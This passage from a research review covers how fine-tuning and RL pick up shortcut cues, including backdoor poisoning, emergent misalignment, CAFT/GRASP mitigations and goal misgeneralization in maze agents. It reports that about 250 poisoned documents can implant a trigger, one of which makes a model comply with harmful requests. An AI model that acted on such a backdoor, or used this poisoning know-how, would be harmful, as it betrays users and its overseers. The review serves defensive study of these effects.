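The cross-entropy weights described earlier may explain this. Once the shortcut gives the examples that agree with it a margin of 5 nats, each counterexample contributes as much to the gradient as *e*⁵, or about 148, agreeing examples. Adding a few thousand more agreeing texts then changes the balance much less than you'd expect from their number. This can't hold without limit, because with a new random sample at every step, as in Qiu's experiments, the expected gradient depends only on the share of counterexamples. Using their count makes most sense when a model passes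 over a fixed dataset a set number of times, since it then trains on each counterexample the same number of times however many other texts there are.

The thresholds in each grammar experiment came from training sets of a single size, so the number of examples and their share of the data rose together. A threshold of 1% meant 20 sentences for Lovering's models and 100 for Warstadt's. If the thresholds depend on the number, these percentages don't apply to larger datasets, which might need a much smaller share.

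In another test, the researchers added one whole conflict cell to the training data and tested on the other. In the example above, they would add Spanish prose, labeled Y because it is prose, and test on English code. The three kinds of training text don't determine the answer, because a model that answers X only for Spanish code fits all three but gets English code wrong. Jha's small networks had largely failed a test of this kind.

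The language models did better. The third combination moved nearly every pair towards the intended cue, by 10 to 20 nats, and corrected the answers on the fourth in 69% of cases. It consistently failed when the shortcut was more than about 12.7 nats stronger than the intended cue. Most of the failures involved behaviors such as lying, which start out much weaker than most other cues. It also hardly helped when the shortcut was a transformation of the whole text, such as leetspeak. A developer who can collect only one kind of counterexample therefore has a reasonable chance of success with an ordinary pair of cues, but a poor chance with the cues that matter most for safety.

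### From labels to behavior

Developers mostly train language models to write answers, not to label texts X or Y. In further experiments with the first 21 cues, the researchers trained models to behave one way on the first category and another way on the second, for example to be cheerful or gloomy, or truthful or deceptive. They then checked whether the behavior followed the same cue as the X and Y labels had.

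On pairs with a clear winner, it always did in the sense that the same cue came out ahead. Individual responses followed it about 90% of the time. The researchers report this as a margin of +0.80, on a scale where +1 means that the behavior always follows the cue, 0 means no relation and −1 means that it always follows the other cue. For three behaviors that matter for safety, the margins were lower on the whole:

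| Trained behavior | Margin | Share of responses that followed the stronger cue |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | +0.83 | about 92% |
| Caution | +0.60 | 80% |
| Disclosure | +0.56 | 78% |

DPO gave almost the same result (+0.80) as SFT (+0.81). The ranking also held for a reward model, which learns from preferences to score answers. The style cues that won the labeling contests also determined its scores.

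A model trained to refuse one kind of request may therefore come to refuse based on language or format. But these experiments concern the cues that trigger a behavior. Lying in a text ranks low as a cue, but this doesn't show that models are slow to learn to lie. The experiments also don't show which of two goals a model would adopt if both earned the same reward.

### Naming the intended cue

The simplest way to change which cue wins is to tell the model which one to use. The researchers replaced the neutral question with an instruction to use a particular cue, such as classifying the passage by how many specific figures it contains and ignoring everything else. The training texts and labels stayed the same, so the cues still agreed on every example.

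They did this for both cues in every pair, and in the large majority of the 1,326 cases the fine-tuned model moved towards the named cue. It usually did so even when that cue had been losing, which is the case a developer cares about. The model relied less on some of the strongest cues when they were named. With Qwen3.6-27B, naming helped even with lying. *Focus On This, Not That! Steering LLMs With Adaptive Feature Specification* (2024) had trained models to focus on or ignore named features, and found that the models could also do this with features they had not seen in training. Inoculation prompting, which a later section covers, names an unwanted behavior instead.

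Results from probes that average over the passage barely changed, even though the instruction came before the passage and could have affected how the model represented it. So naming a cue in the instruction can change which cue wins without making the named cue noticeably easier to read from the passage. Naming may still change how much of the cue reaches the last token, where activation shifts predicted the outcome better. It also gives the model new information about what the answer should depend on. A model that can already follow the instruction gets many training texts right for the intended reason from the start, which leaves less error for training to remove by other means. Naming is therefore useful in practice, but it isn't a clean test of whether availability causes reliance.

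### Removing a concept during fine-tuning

A more direct test would make one cue harder to use and leave the prompt and data alone. Casademunt and colleagues came close to this in 2025 with *concept ablation fine-tuning* (CAFT), which they describe in *Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning*. An earlier method, Shift, from *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024), also works without data that separates the cues, but removes unwanted features from a circuit after the fact. CAFT prevents the model from using them while it learns:

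1. Find directions in the model's activations that correspond to unwanted concepts. The researchers either took the main directions in which ordinary fine-tuning had changed the activations (principal component analysis), or used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations down into many components of which few are active at once. People then read texts that activated each direction strongly and decided which directions to remove.
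2. Fine-tune the model while removing those directions. For a direction *v* of length 1, this replaces each activation *h* with *h* − (*h* · *v*)*v*, so later layers receive no information along *v* and no gradient passes through it.
3. Use the finished model normally, without removing anything.

Two of the tasks had a shortcut in every training example. In one, the model chose the pronoun that grammatically fit a sentence, but the pronoun's gender always matched a stereotype about the profession. In the other, each prompt contained two multiple-choice questions, and the model had to learn which one to answer. When the tests reversed the correlation, CAFT raised accuracy from near 0% to near 100% in some cases. It failed when the two questions were about subject-verb agreement and pronouns, because the researchers couldn't find separate directions for such similar concepts.

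They also applied CAFT to models that learn to write insecure code and then give harmful answers to unrelated questions, an effect called emergent misalignment. It reduced the harmful answers 18-fold in one model and 6-fold in another, and both still wrote insecure code. Removing random directions or training on fewer examples worked less well, so the benefit didn't come simply from learning less.

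Because the data stayed the same, these results are good evidence that a model's reliance on a cue depends on whether the cue is usable during training. They are weaker evidence for the ranking's implication that a somewhat more available cue should win by a somewhat larger margin, because they come from taking a cue away completely. The intensity experiment tested degrees of availability, but by changing the texts.

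It is also unclear how CAFT works. The method changes both the activations and the gradients, and Casademunt and colleagues later tested the two changes separately in the insecure-code setting. In one model, changing only the activations worked nearly as well as the full method. In the other, this had no effect, but blocking only the gradients recovered most of the benefit. They think removing the directions may have pushed the first model *towards* misalignment during training, which would leave it less to learn from the data. In that case, the method would work by supplying the unwanted trait, much as a prompt can, rather than by making it unavailable.

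In *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026) object to removing the concept at all, because the model may need it for the task. Their method, GRASP, fine-tunes the model normally and finds the strongest single direction of change in each adapted weight matrix. It then restarts from the original model and removes that direction from every gradient. The model keeps what it had already learned about the concept but can't learn new reliance on it along that direction. In a 32-billion-parameter coding model, this removed all the measured misalignment and preserved 98% of the performance gained on the task.

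Here the concept remained in the model, but fine-tuning produced no measurable reliance on it. Even when a cue is present and readable, the model comes to rely on it only if the gradient strengthens the model's use of it. Availability influences which cue the gradient strengthens first, and blocking the gradient removes that influence.

GRASP doesn't require labels, but it assumes that the unwanted trait pushes every example in the same direction while the task varies. This is plausible when a malicious persona appears across many kinds of insecure code. But when the two cues are equally uniform, as with Spanish code and English prose, the strongest direction could just as well come from the intended cue.

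## How often a cue must appear: verbs, trigger phrases and tool tags

In the experiments where text features competed, both cues were equally frequent. Other experiments vary frequency directly, and their results depend on whether "frequent" means many examples, a large share of the training data, or more examples than a competing cue has.

### Verbs

Wei, Garrette and colleagues (2021) studied whether BERT matches English verbs to their subjects in *Frequency Effects on Syntactic Rule Learning in Transformers*. They trained copies of the model from scratch on about 2.3 billion tokens of Wikipedia and tested them on sentences with the verb hidden. In "The section ___ nothing", BERT was right if it scored "adds" higher than "add".

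After ordinary training, BERT's errors depended strongly on frequency. On grammatical but meaningless sentences, it chose the wrong verb form 2.2% of the time when the correct form was at least 16 times as common as the wrong one, and 62.5% of the time when the correct form was at least 16 times rarer. But a form that is more common than its counterpart usually also has a high total count. To separate the effects of relative frequency and total count, the researchers removed every training sentence containing any of 60 chosen verbs, then put back controlled numbers of those sentences.

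They first kept the singular and plural forms equally common and varied the count of each from 1 to 10,000. Errors fell steadily as the count rose. Then they held one form at 100 or 1,000 occurrences and varied the other, which gave ratios from 1:100 to 100:1. When the other form became more common, BERT made more errors on the form whose count hadn't changed.

Probes suggested that the two effects have different causes. When BERT had rarely seen a verb form, a probe often couldn't tell from the model's activations whether the form was singular or plural. These errors and errors about the subject roughly accounted for BERT's mistakes on rare verbs. BERT seemed to need 10 to 100 examples of a form to learn whether it was singular or plural. The ratio between the forms had no clear effect on the probe, so BERT often preferred the common form even when its activations contained the information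 needed to choose the other.

A higher count therefore made the intended cue more available, while the ratio worked more like the label skew in Alavi's linear model. Some preference for the common form is reasonable if the model is unsure about the subject. If the sentence favors the singular by 19 to 1 but the plural form is 16 times as common, the combined odds are only 19 to 16 in favor of the singular. Wei and colleagues couldn't tell whether a strong preference of this kind overrode the grammatical rule or BERT had no such rule.

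As in the grammar experiments, all the models trained on nearly the same amount of text, so the results don't separate a verb's count from its share of the data.

### Rare trigger phrases

Research on backdoors does separate the number of times a cue appears from its share of the training data. A *backdoor* is a behavior that a model shows only when its input contains a particular trigger. An attacker can create one by adding documents to the training data. The trigger is extremely rare, but it is a perfectly reliable cue if it appears only in the attacker's documents.

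In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) pre-trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, giving larger models proportionally more text. The data included 100, 250 or 500 documents that linked a trigger phrase to gibberish. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked at every model size with 250, although those 250 made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and only 0.00016% for the largest. Earlier studies had assumed that an attacker needs to control a certain percentage of the data.

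Larger models tend to learn more from each example, which could have made up for the smaller share. The researchers therefore also trained the two smallest sizes on half and on twice the usual amount of text. In training curves published by Anthropic, one of the organizations behind the study, the smallest model began to produce gibberish after roughly 150 to 250 of the documents with all three amounts of text. The effect of 250 documents varied somewhat with model size and was weakest in the smallest model, where they made up the largest share of the data.

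In another experiment, Souly and colleagues continued pre-training a 6.9-billion-parameter model on data that linked a trigger to a switch from English to German. They varied the share of such examples from 0.1% to 5%, and the trigger's success again depended mainly on how many the model had seen. The model needed more examples when many were in the same training batch. The researchers suggest that it needs a certain number of successive updates on the trigger, in which case the number of updates matters more than the number of documents.

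The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning, where the trigger made Llama 3.1 8B comply with harmful requests it otherwise refused. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on how often the trigger worked.

However, 250 isn't a general threshold. The behaviors were simple, the largest model had 13 billion parameters, and the researchers didn't test whether backdoors from pre-training survive realistic safety training. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the language switch. *SilentCall* (2026) also found that the number of examples mattered rather than their share of the training data, but its behavior required several times as many. In *ToxScreen* (2026), whether a model learned a trigger at all varied irregularly with the behavior, the model and its size.

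Clean data probably offers so little protection because it doesn't contain the trigger, so it lowers the trigger's share of the data without providing any counterexamples. *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (2026) offers a more mathematical explanation, based on a single artificial neuron. If the poisoned share of the data is π, the strength that a trigger needs grows as π^(−1/2) in a model with fixed internal features, but only as π^(−1/4) in one that learns its features. When the share falls by a factor of 10,000, the trigger must become 100 times as strong in the first case and 10 times in the second. This explains why dilution might matter less than expected, but it doesn't fully explain a constant count of poisoned examples, because the share still has some effect in this analysis.

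### Words that open a chain of reasoning

Cues of this kind can also arise without an attacker. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (Wang, Dravid et al., 2026) studied Olmo-3-7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, before any fine-tuning. The model got 42% right on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems. When the researchers started each of its answers with a period, a paragraph break and the word "Okay", it got 78% right, slightly more than a version trained with reinforcement learning (75%).

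They traced this effect to *mid-training*, a late stage of pre-training on more selected data. That data included 148,607 synthetic reasoning traces, texts in which a model works through a problem step by step. "Okay" opened 82.5% of them. To test whether this association caused the effect, the researchers repeated part of mid-training from the same checkpoint on three versions of the data:

- The *base* version left the text unchanged.
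- The *rename* version replaced "okay" with "chicken" everywhere.
- The *redirect* version also replaced the label "Question:" with "Okay," in a collection of short questions and answers, so that "Okay" now introduced a question.

The table shows accuracy on MATH-500 when the answer began with each word:

| Opening word | Base | Rename | Redirect |
|---|---|---|---|
| None supplied | 13.8% | 23.3% | 26.7% |
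| Okay | 31.9% | 38.3% | 0.2% |
| Chicken | 2.4% | 37.2% | 40.1% |
| Alright | 30.9% | 37.8% | 40.1% |
| Hmm | 30.4% | 37.5% | 40.2% |

The scores are lower than the released model's, partly because these runs used a tenth of its mid-training data. In a full-length run with the renamed data, "Chicken" reached 76.9%, compared with 18.2% for the unedited model at the same stage.

Renaming "Okay" to an arbitrary word throughout the mid-training data gave that word nearly the same effect. But "Okay" kept its effect too, possibly because it had already improved accuracy before mid-training. It lost the effect only when the new data associated it with something else. After this redirect, a model that started with "Okay" typically wrote a new question instead of solving the one it had.

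The counts in the mid-training data don't predict these accuracies. "Okay" opened about 122,600 traces, "Alright" about 9,200 and "Hmm" 13, yet all three worked equally well in the base version. The model had presumably learned from earlier text that these words introduce someone thinking aloud. Frequency did affect how likely the model was to write a word unprompted. After the renaming, the probability that it would continue a paragraph break with "Okay" fell from 0.15 to about 0.0000005. How often a cue appears can therefore change separately from what the model does after it.

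For a word without a suitable history, the count seems to matter more. Wang and colleagues repeated the experiment on SmolLM3-3B, a smaller open model, with different amounts of reasoning data:

| New word | Trace openings changed | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Accuracy with the original word after renaming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chicken, for "Okay" | 1,371 | 1.1% | 11.7% | 19.0% |
| Duck, for "Alright" | 2,340 | 2.9% | 14.1% | 25.3% |
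| Chicken, for "Okay" | 25,510 | 1.4% | 25.8% | 25.9% |

In the first row, nearly all the traces began with "Chicken", while in the second, less than a tenth began with "Duck". Accuracy in both rows was somewhat more than half that achieved with the original word, which suggests that the number of traces beginning with the word mattered more than their share of the total. This evidence is weak because each row comes from one training run, and the two smaller edits used different words and different amounts of reasoning data.

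A cue's effect can also depend on its position. In SmolLM3's training data, "Okay" had followed a marker that opens the model's reasoning. The redirect with the larger amount of reasoning data changed what "Okay" meant only after a paragraph break, where it scored 2.4%, while it still scored 25.0% after the marker.

In a similar test of a prompt instruction, the researchers replaced "step by step" with "duck duck goose" throughout Olmo's mid-training data and supplied no opening words. Accuracy with "Think duck duck goose" rose from 6.4% to 16.5%, while accuracy with "Think step by step" rose from 12.2% to 14.9%. Much of an instruction's effect can therefore come from the texts in which it appeared, whatever its words ordinarily mean. The method may not work for every model, as none of the openings the researchers tried was effective for Llama-3.1-8B.

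### Tags that accompany tool use

The ordinary meaning of a cue seemed to matter much more in a study of reinforcement learning. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 500 factual questions, which usually call for a web search, and 500 mathematics problems, for which it could run Python code. They rewarded the model for correct final answers and, in each run, added a tag to every question of one kind. They then gave the trained model mathematics problems with and without the tag and compared how often it searched the web.

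The table shows the difference in percentage points when the tag appeared with the factual questions in training. DeepMath's problems are harder than those in GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems.

| Tag | DeepMath | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| A label like those in a web index | +19.9 | +39.2 |
| The word "reference" in brackets | +7.7 | +20.1 |
| An instruction to mark the final answer | +21.7 | +9.5 |
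| The header of a Python notebook cell | +3.5 | +0.5 |
| The word "code" in brackets | +0.1 | 0.0 |
| The first line of a Python script | +0.4 | +0.3 |

All six tags were equally frequent and reliable, but the three related to code had almost no effect. An untrained model rarely searched when given any of the tags, so their meaning alone wasn't enough to cause the searches. The model seems to have learned the association more readily when the tag's existing meaning fitted the tool.

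There are two reasons for caution. First, the instruction to mark the final answer has no obvious connection with searching, but the researchers note that it is common in systems that retrieve documents. It was also the only tag that came after the question, so its position may have contributed. Second, on a mathematics problem, a code tag suggests using Python rather than searching, so the model might have learned to associate the tag with searching and still not have searched. A meaningless tag would help separate these explanations, but the researchers didn't try one.

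"Chicken" shows that a word can acquire an effect unrelated to its meaning, but Olmo's training included more than 100,000 traces that began with it. The tool-use training lasted 30 steps of 64 prompts, so only about 960 prompts had a tag, with eight attempts at each. A model may need fewer examples when a cue's meaning fits its intended effect, much as earlier exposure reduced the number needed for "Hmm". If so, the code tags might have had a larger effect after longer training.

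When the researchers attached code-related tags to the mathematics problems instead, the tags hardly increased unnecessary use of Python on factual questions. The largest increase on the main factual test was 5.2 points, and the same tag produced an increase of 4.1 points in a model trained without tags. This comparison is weak evidence about whether a tag's meaning matters, because the model had barely learned the mathematics task. Its accuracy on mathematics stayed between about 45% and 50%, while its accuracy on factual questions rose from about 45% to 75%. Search-related tags on the mathematics problems had no clear effect on Python use either. Yang and colleagues conclude that a model must learn to use a tool well before it can associate a cue with that tool.

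They also varied reliability, using the instruction to mark the final answer as the tag. When the tag accompanied search questions 100% of the time, it increased searches on DeepMath by 21.7 points. The increase was 12.1 points at 90% reliability, 11.7 at 80% and zero at 70%. In Alavi's linear model, the weight would fall gradually, from 1.4 at 80% to 0.8 at 70%, so the drop to zero suggests a threshold. But the researchers ran each condition only once, and any threshold could easily be different for other tags or longer training.

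An unnecessary search often does no harm, since the model can ignore the results and still answer correctly. When the researchers had another language model judge each tool call and subtracted reward for unnecessary calls, the effect of the search tags almost disappeared.

### Count, share or reliability

The share of the data can matter a great deal when a model has limited capacity, though the backdoor results might suggest otherwise. Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, mixed invented biographies with ordinary web text. A model with 70 million parameters learned almost nothing from 320,000 biographies when they made up 20% of the data, even after it had seen each one about 3,000 times. It began to learn them steadily only when their share rose above 30%.

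Their explanation is that a small model can't store everything, so training favors whatever reduces its average error most. A fact that makes up too little of the training data doesn't get stored, even if it appears many times in total. The critical share was lower for larger models. Keeping only a random subset of the biographies also helped, because each remaining one appeared more often.

A trigger that leads to gibberish is one simple rule and presumably takes up very little capacity, whereas 320,000 biographies with five facts each contain 1.6 million facts. This probably explains much of the difference from Souly and colleagues' results, but perhaps not all of it, because Gu and colleagues found a similar threshold when they taught small models to calculate the slope between two points, which is also a single skill.

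The number of times a cue appears is therefore a better predictor than its share of the training data when the cue is new to the model, the behavior is simple, and the rest of the data doesn't contradict it. The count was also the better predictor for counterexamples in the experiments where text features competed. The share matters more when many things compete for a small model's capacity. When two outputs compete in the same context, as singular and plural verbs do, it matters how often each appears relative to the other. When the same cue appears with different outcomes, its reliability matters most.

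Suppose a training set has 1,000 examples, and 500 of them contain a tag that always appears with a search. Adding 100,000 examples without the tag reduces the share of examples that contain it from 50% to 0.5%, but the backdoor experiments suggest that the model would still learn the association. If we instead add 500 examples that pair the tag with Python to the original set, the tag's share rises to 67%, but its reliability falls to 50%, and Yang and colleagues found almost no effect at that level.

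## Goals in maze-playing agents: how many episodes must separate the goal from its proxy

The tags in the tool-use experiments led models to search unnecessarily, but the models still answered the question. A shortcut can also replace the goal itself. *Goal misgeneralization* occurs when an agent stays competent in new situations but pursues something other than what its designers rewarded. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists it among the ways AI models can become misaligned, and illustrates it with an agent that went to a coin's old location after the coin had moved.

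*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) describes agents trained on CoinRun, a platform game in which the agent starts on the left, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward for reaching a coin. In training the coin was always at the right end of the level, so running right and seeking the coin earned the same reward. When the coin was placed at random, the agent still handled the obstacles but usually ran past the coin to the end of the level.

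An agent's "goal" is only the reward that its behavior appears to maximize, and more than one reward may fit the same behavior. The agent could have learned to run right or to reach the wall behind the coin. When the researchers made the wall permeable, the agent ran through it all 114 times it reached it. Yet the part of the network that estimates future reward gave its highest values to positions just in front of the wall, so this part had learned a different proxy from the part that chooses actions.

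Even an agent that ignores the coin will sometimes run into it, so this conflict test needs a baseline. In a follow-up study, *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent got the coin in 59.1% of test levels, only 3.6 percentage points more than a baseline agent (55.5%).

Langosco and colleagues also placed the coin randomly in some of the training levels. Doing so in only 2% of levels made agents pursue the coin much more often, and higher shares helped further. Varying the coin's position slightly in every level also worked in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), where spreading coins over the rightmost 20% of each level was enough for the agent to find them anywhere. But when Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find cheese near the corner of a maze, it kept using the corner as a proxy until the cheese's possible positions covered quite a large region.

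### Levels that distinguish the two goals

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, asked how rare the levels that separate the goal from its proxy can be. A *level* is one configuration of the environment, such as one maze. It is *non-distinguishing* if every best way of pursuing the proxy goal is also a best way of pursuing the true goal, and *distinguishing* if some best way of pursuing the proxy goal loses more than a set amount *C* of true reward. The share of distinguishing levels is α in training and β after deployment.

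Distinguishing levels correspond to counterexamples. The first theorem concerns ordinary training, which maximizes average reward over a fixed mix of levels. Suppose rewards run from 0 to 1 and training stops at a policy (a rule for choosing actions) whose average reward is within ε of the best possible. If α, the share of distinguishing levels in the mix, is no larger than ε, that policy may always pursue the proxy goal.

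An agent that always pursues the proxy does as well as possible on training levels that don't distinguish the proxy from the goal. It can lose at most 1 on each level that does, so if a fraction α of training levels are distinguishing, its average loss is at most α. With α = 0.01, training that stops within 0.01 of the best average reward may leave the agent pursuing the proxy. If 95% of the levels after deployment are distinguishing and the agent loses more than 0.8 on each by pursuing the proxy, its average loss is more than 0.95 × 0.8 = 0.76.

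The theorem shows only that failure is possible. Many policies, including the intended one, lie within 0.01 of the best, and the proof does not determine which of them training produces. That depends on factors such as how available the proxy is.

### The share needed in practice

To measure the share, Abdel Sadek and colleagues built three small grid worlds in which a mouse moves through a maze. They varied α from 0.00001 to 0.1 and tested the agents on levels that were nearly all distinguishing.

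| Environment | True goal | Proxy goal | Share at which ordinary training stopped failing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | reach the cheese | reach the top left corner | about 10% |
| Cheese on a dish | reach the cheese | reach the dish | about 1% |
| Keys and chests | open chests | collect keys | about 10% |

In the third environment, training levels usually had 3 keys and 10 chests, so nearly every key was worth collecting. Distinguishing levels had 10 keys and 3 chests. Agents that failed on these levels collected far more keys than they could use. All the agents that failed on distinguishing levels were still competent on ordinary ones.

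The 2% that was enough in CoinRun is therefore not a general threshold. Yang and colleagues found that a tool-use shortcut persisted even when a fifth of its cases contradicted it. The thresholds vary partly because the proxies differ in availability. In the dish environment, the input encoded the dish's position six times and the cheese's once. When the researchers encoded both once, ordinary training was fairly robust even at low α, and extra copies of the dish's position made failure much more likely. Repeating the position resembles the amplification that Hermann and colleagues used in their synthetic data, applied here to goals.

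The number of mazes that separate the goal from its proxy may matter as well as their share. In the corner and dish environments, agents trained for 200 million steps, in cycles of 256 mazes with 128 steps each. If every cycle used new mazes, an agent saw about 1.6 million of them. When 1% of mazes had the cheese away from the corner, an agent could therefore see about 16,000 of these and still head for the corner. Souly and colleagues' backdoors needed only 250 documents, but no other training text taught the model a different response to the trigger, whereas running to the corner earned the full reward in the other 99% of mazes.

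The researchers also trained agents in the dish environment for longer. At α = 0.1%, the failure gradually disappeared after 200 million steps. At lower shares, it persisted even after 1.5 billion steps. By the same arithmetic, a share of 0.1% gives about 1,600 distinguishing mazes in 200 million steps and 12,000 in 1.5 billion, while 0.01% gives about 1,200 in 1.5 billion. These results fit the explanation that agents need several thousand distinguishing mazes about as well as the explanation that they need a minimum share. Telling the two apart would require comparing runs with equal counts but different shares.

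### Choosing levels by regret

Abdel Sadek and colleagues' second theorem concerns a different training objective. The *regret* of a policy in a level is the best achievable reward minus the reward the policy gets. Suppose an adversary can choose any mix of levels and always picks the one where the agent's regret is highest. Training then looks for the policy whose worst-case regret is lowest. The guarantee follows in three steps:

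1. A policy that can see the level can act optimally in every one, so the lowest possible worst-case regret is zero.
2. Training that comes within ε of this optimum produces a policy whose regret is at most ε on the adversary's worst mix.
3. The adversary could have chosen the mix of levels that the agent meets after deployment, so its regret there is also at most ε.

With ε = 0.01, the agent loses at most 0.01 after deployment instead of more than 0.76. This limit doesn't depend on the share α, because the adversary can concentrate on distinguishing levels however rare they are.

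Practical methods approximate the adversary. Prioritized level replay samples new levels from the ordinary mix, estimates the agent's regret on each, and stores the 4,096 levels with the highest estimates. The agent trains only on these. An agent that always runs to the corner has zero regret when the cheese is there and regret close to 1 when the cheese is somewhere else it could have reached. At α = 1%, about 1,000 of the first 100,000 mazes have the cheese elsewhere, enough to fill about a quarter of the 4,096 places. Another method, ACCEL, also makes edited copies of stored levels, for example by moving walls, so it can produce more examples of a rare case.

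In the corner environment, every regret-based method generalized correctly at α = 1%, where ordinary training failed, and some also did so at lower values of α. Regret-based training took about twice as long as ordinary training on the same hardware.

Regret-based selection discards mazes where the cheese is unreachable, because they have zero regret. When the researchers instead selected levels on which the agent scored badly, these impossible mazes took up around 80% of the store in most settings, and the agents failed to learn even the ordinary levels.

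The weak point is estimating regret, because the best achievable reward is normally unknown. The practical estimate replaced it with the highest reward that any attempt on that level had earned so far. In keys and chests, agents rarely did well by chance on levels with few chests, so the estimated best was too low and regret on those levels looked small. ACCEL with this estimate did worse there than ordinary training. With the true best reward, computed by a search algorithm, ACCEL generalized well in all three environments at every positive α tested, down to 0.001%. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (Mead, Lacerda and colleagues, 2026) also reports that current estimates miss challenging levels, and proposes a new estimate that identified them better, especially in large environments.

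Regret-based training also can't select levels that never occur. At α = 0, it succeeded only when ACCEL's edits could move the cheese away from the dish or corner, or swap the numbers of keys and chests. The method also requires the reward to be correct on rare levels, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that designers may well get it wrong there.

### Color, shape and chance

All these experiments compare one goal with one proxy in a single training phase. The next question is what an agent pursues when training leaves several properties of its goal undetermined, or when the goal changes partway through training.

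Langosco and colleagues trained a maze agent to reach a yellow line, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, which suggests a preference for color over shape. In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) trained more than 1,000 agents in a simplified version of this setup. In the original, shrinking the image made lines invisible about half the time but gems only about a fifth of the time, so the gem was easier to see. After they removed this difference, most agents still preferred the gem to a red line. But many also preferred a green line to the gem, which a simple preference for color over shape would not predict.

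The agents received separate red, green and blue images, and a yellow object appears in both the red and the green one. An agent that had learned to detect the line in the green image could therefore detect both a green line and a yellow gem, while one that used the red image could detect only the gem. The image an agent used was arbitrary and could change with the random seed, the number that fixes a run's random choices. This accounted for only about half of the variation in a related preference (R² = 0.56), but a single agent's apparent choice between "color" and "shape" is still weak evidence about what training generally produces.

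### Goals learned one after another

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied many training histories instead. Their agents moved through 8×8 mazes towards an object with one of three colors (black, red or blue) and one of four shapes (cross, diamond, plus or ring). They trained 12 agents on one object each, then trained a separate copy of each agent on each of eight red or black objects, for a total of 108 agents. They then tested every agent on all 276 pairs of 24 objects, using 100 mazes per pair. Some of the objects had a color or shape that was new to the agent.

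These preferences were mostly consistent, although nothing in training had required them to be. For each agent, Brown and Young gave every object a score, like the strength scores for text features. Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs correctly predicted the preferred object in 89.7% of the remaining pairs, excluding near-ties.

Shape influenced the agents' choices more than color did, the opposite of what Langosco and colleagues seemed to find with their agent. The cross had the strongest influence and black had the weakest, presumably because the walls were also black. Each training history had only one random seed, so given Ramanauskas and Şimşek's results, the averages over many agents are more trustworthy than the result from any single agent.

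Agents kept preferences from earlier goals. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still strongly preferred blue and diamond-shaped objects, although the second phase had never rewarded either. Earlier goals could also block new ones. When an agent that had already learned to pursue another red object was trained on a red cross, it came to value red more but hardly valued the cross shape. Reversing the order of two goals that shared a property could therefore change the final preferences considerably. Brown and Young compare the blocking to gradient starvation.

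### Latent policy gradients

Brown and Young then tried to predict an agent's preferences from its training history alone. Their method, *latent policy gradients*, replaces the agent's 4.8 million parameters with ten numbers and simulates how training would change them:

1. Describe each object by a list φ of ten entries, one for each of four colors and six shapes. The entries for the object's own color and shape are 1 and the rest are 0.
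2. Give the object the value *v* = φ · *Sw*. Here *w* is the list of ten changing numbers, and *S* is a fixed table that determines how quickly each property gains value and how learning about one property affects another.
3. Convert values into choices. With one object, the simulated agent reaches it with probability *p* = 1/(1 + e^(−*v*)). With two, the chances of reaching the first, the second or neither are in the ratio e^(*v*₁) : e^(*v*₂) : 1.
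4. Simulate a training phase by changing *w* in small steps that increase *p* + τ*h*(*p*) for the training goal. The term *h*(*p*) is largest when the agent is undecided, so τ controls how reliably the agent ends up pursuing its goal.
5. Start the next phase from the *w* that the last one produced.
6. Compare the predicted choices with those of the real agents, and adjust *S*, τ and the starting value of *w* to reduce the error. These are 57 numbers in all, shared by every agent.

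Without a second object in the maze, each step is proportional to

(1 − τ*v*) · *p*(1 − *p*) · *S*ᵀφ

so learning stops when the goal's value reaches 1/τ. The fitted τ was 0.70, which puts this target at about 1.43. A phase only closes the gap between the goal's current value and the target, and it divides the increase among the goal's properties according to their strengths.

The fitted strengths were about 4.5 for red, 6.1 for plus and 8.9 for cross. Ignoring the effects between properties and starting from zero, one can work out what happens when training runs to completion:

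| Training history | Value of red | Value of plus | Value of cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 0.48 | 0 | 0.95 |
| Red plus, then red cross | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.55 |
| Red cross, then red plus | 0.88 | 0.55 | 0.95 |

In the second row, red already has a value of 0.61 after the first phase, so the red cross starts closer to its target and the cross shape gains only 0.55 instead of 0.95. The plus shape keeps its value because nothing in the second phase changes it. The same few equations produce persistence, blocking and the effect of order. The Rescorla-Wagner model of animal conditioning has similar dynamics, and Brown and Young partly based their method on it.

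To test the method, the researchers added agents that had trained with a second, unrewarded object in the maze, bringing the total to 298 agents. On the data used for fitting, the method identified the preferred object in 87.7% of pairs that weren't near-ties. This fell to 79.0% when they rescaled the results to leave out episodes in which the agent reached neither object. So part of the higher figure comes from predicting whether an agent would reach either object.

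Tests on new training histories are more informative. The average prediction error on these (measured by KL divergence, where zero is perfect) was 0.153, almost the same as on the fitted data. Random guessing gave 0.368. A set of scores fitted directly to each agent's own choices gave 0.092, so the method achieved a little under 80% of the improvement over random guessing that such scores allow. When fitted only to one-phase agents, the method also worked on two-phase agents, though less accurately (0.185).

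A simpler version of the prediction that used only the last training goal had an error of 0.207 on new histories, while one that treated both phases as simultaneous had an error of 0.155. Earlier phases therefore matter. Their order has an effect in particular cases, but knowing which goals an agent has trained on is nearly enough to predict its average preferences.

### From small agents to language models

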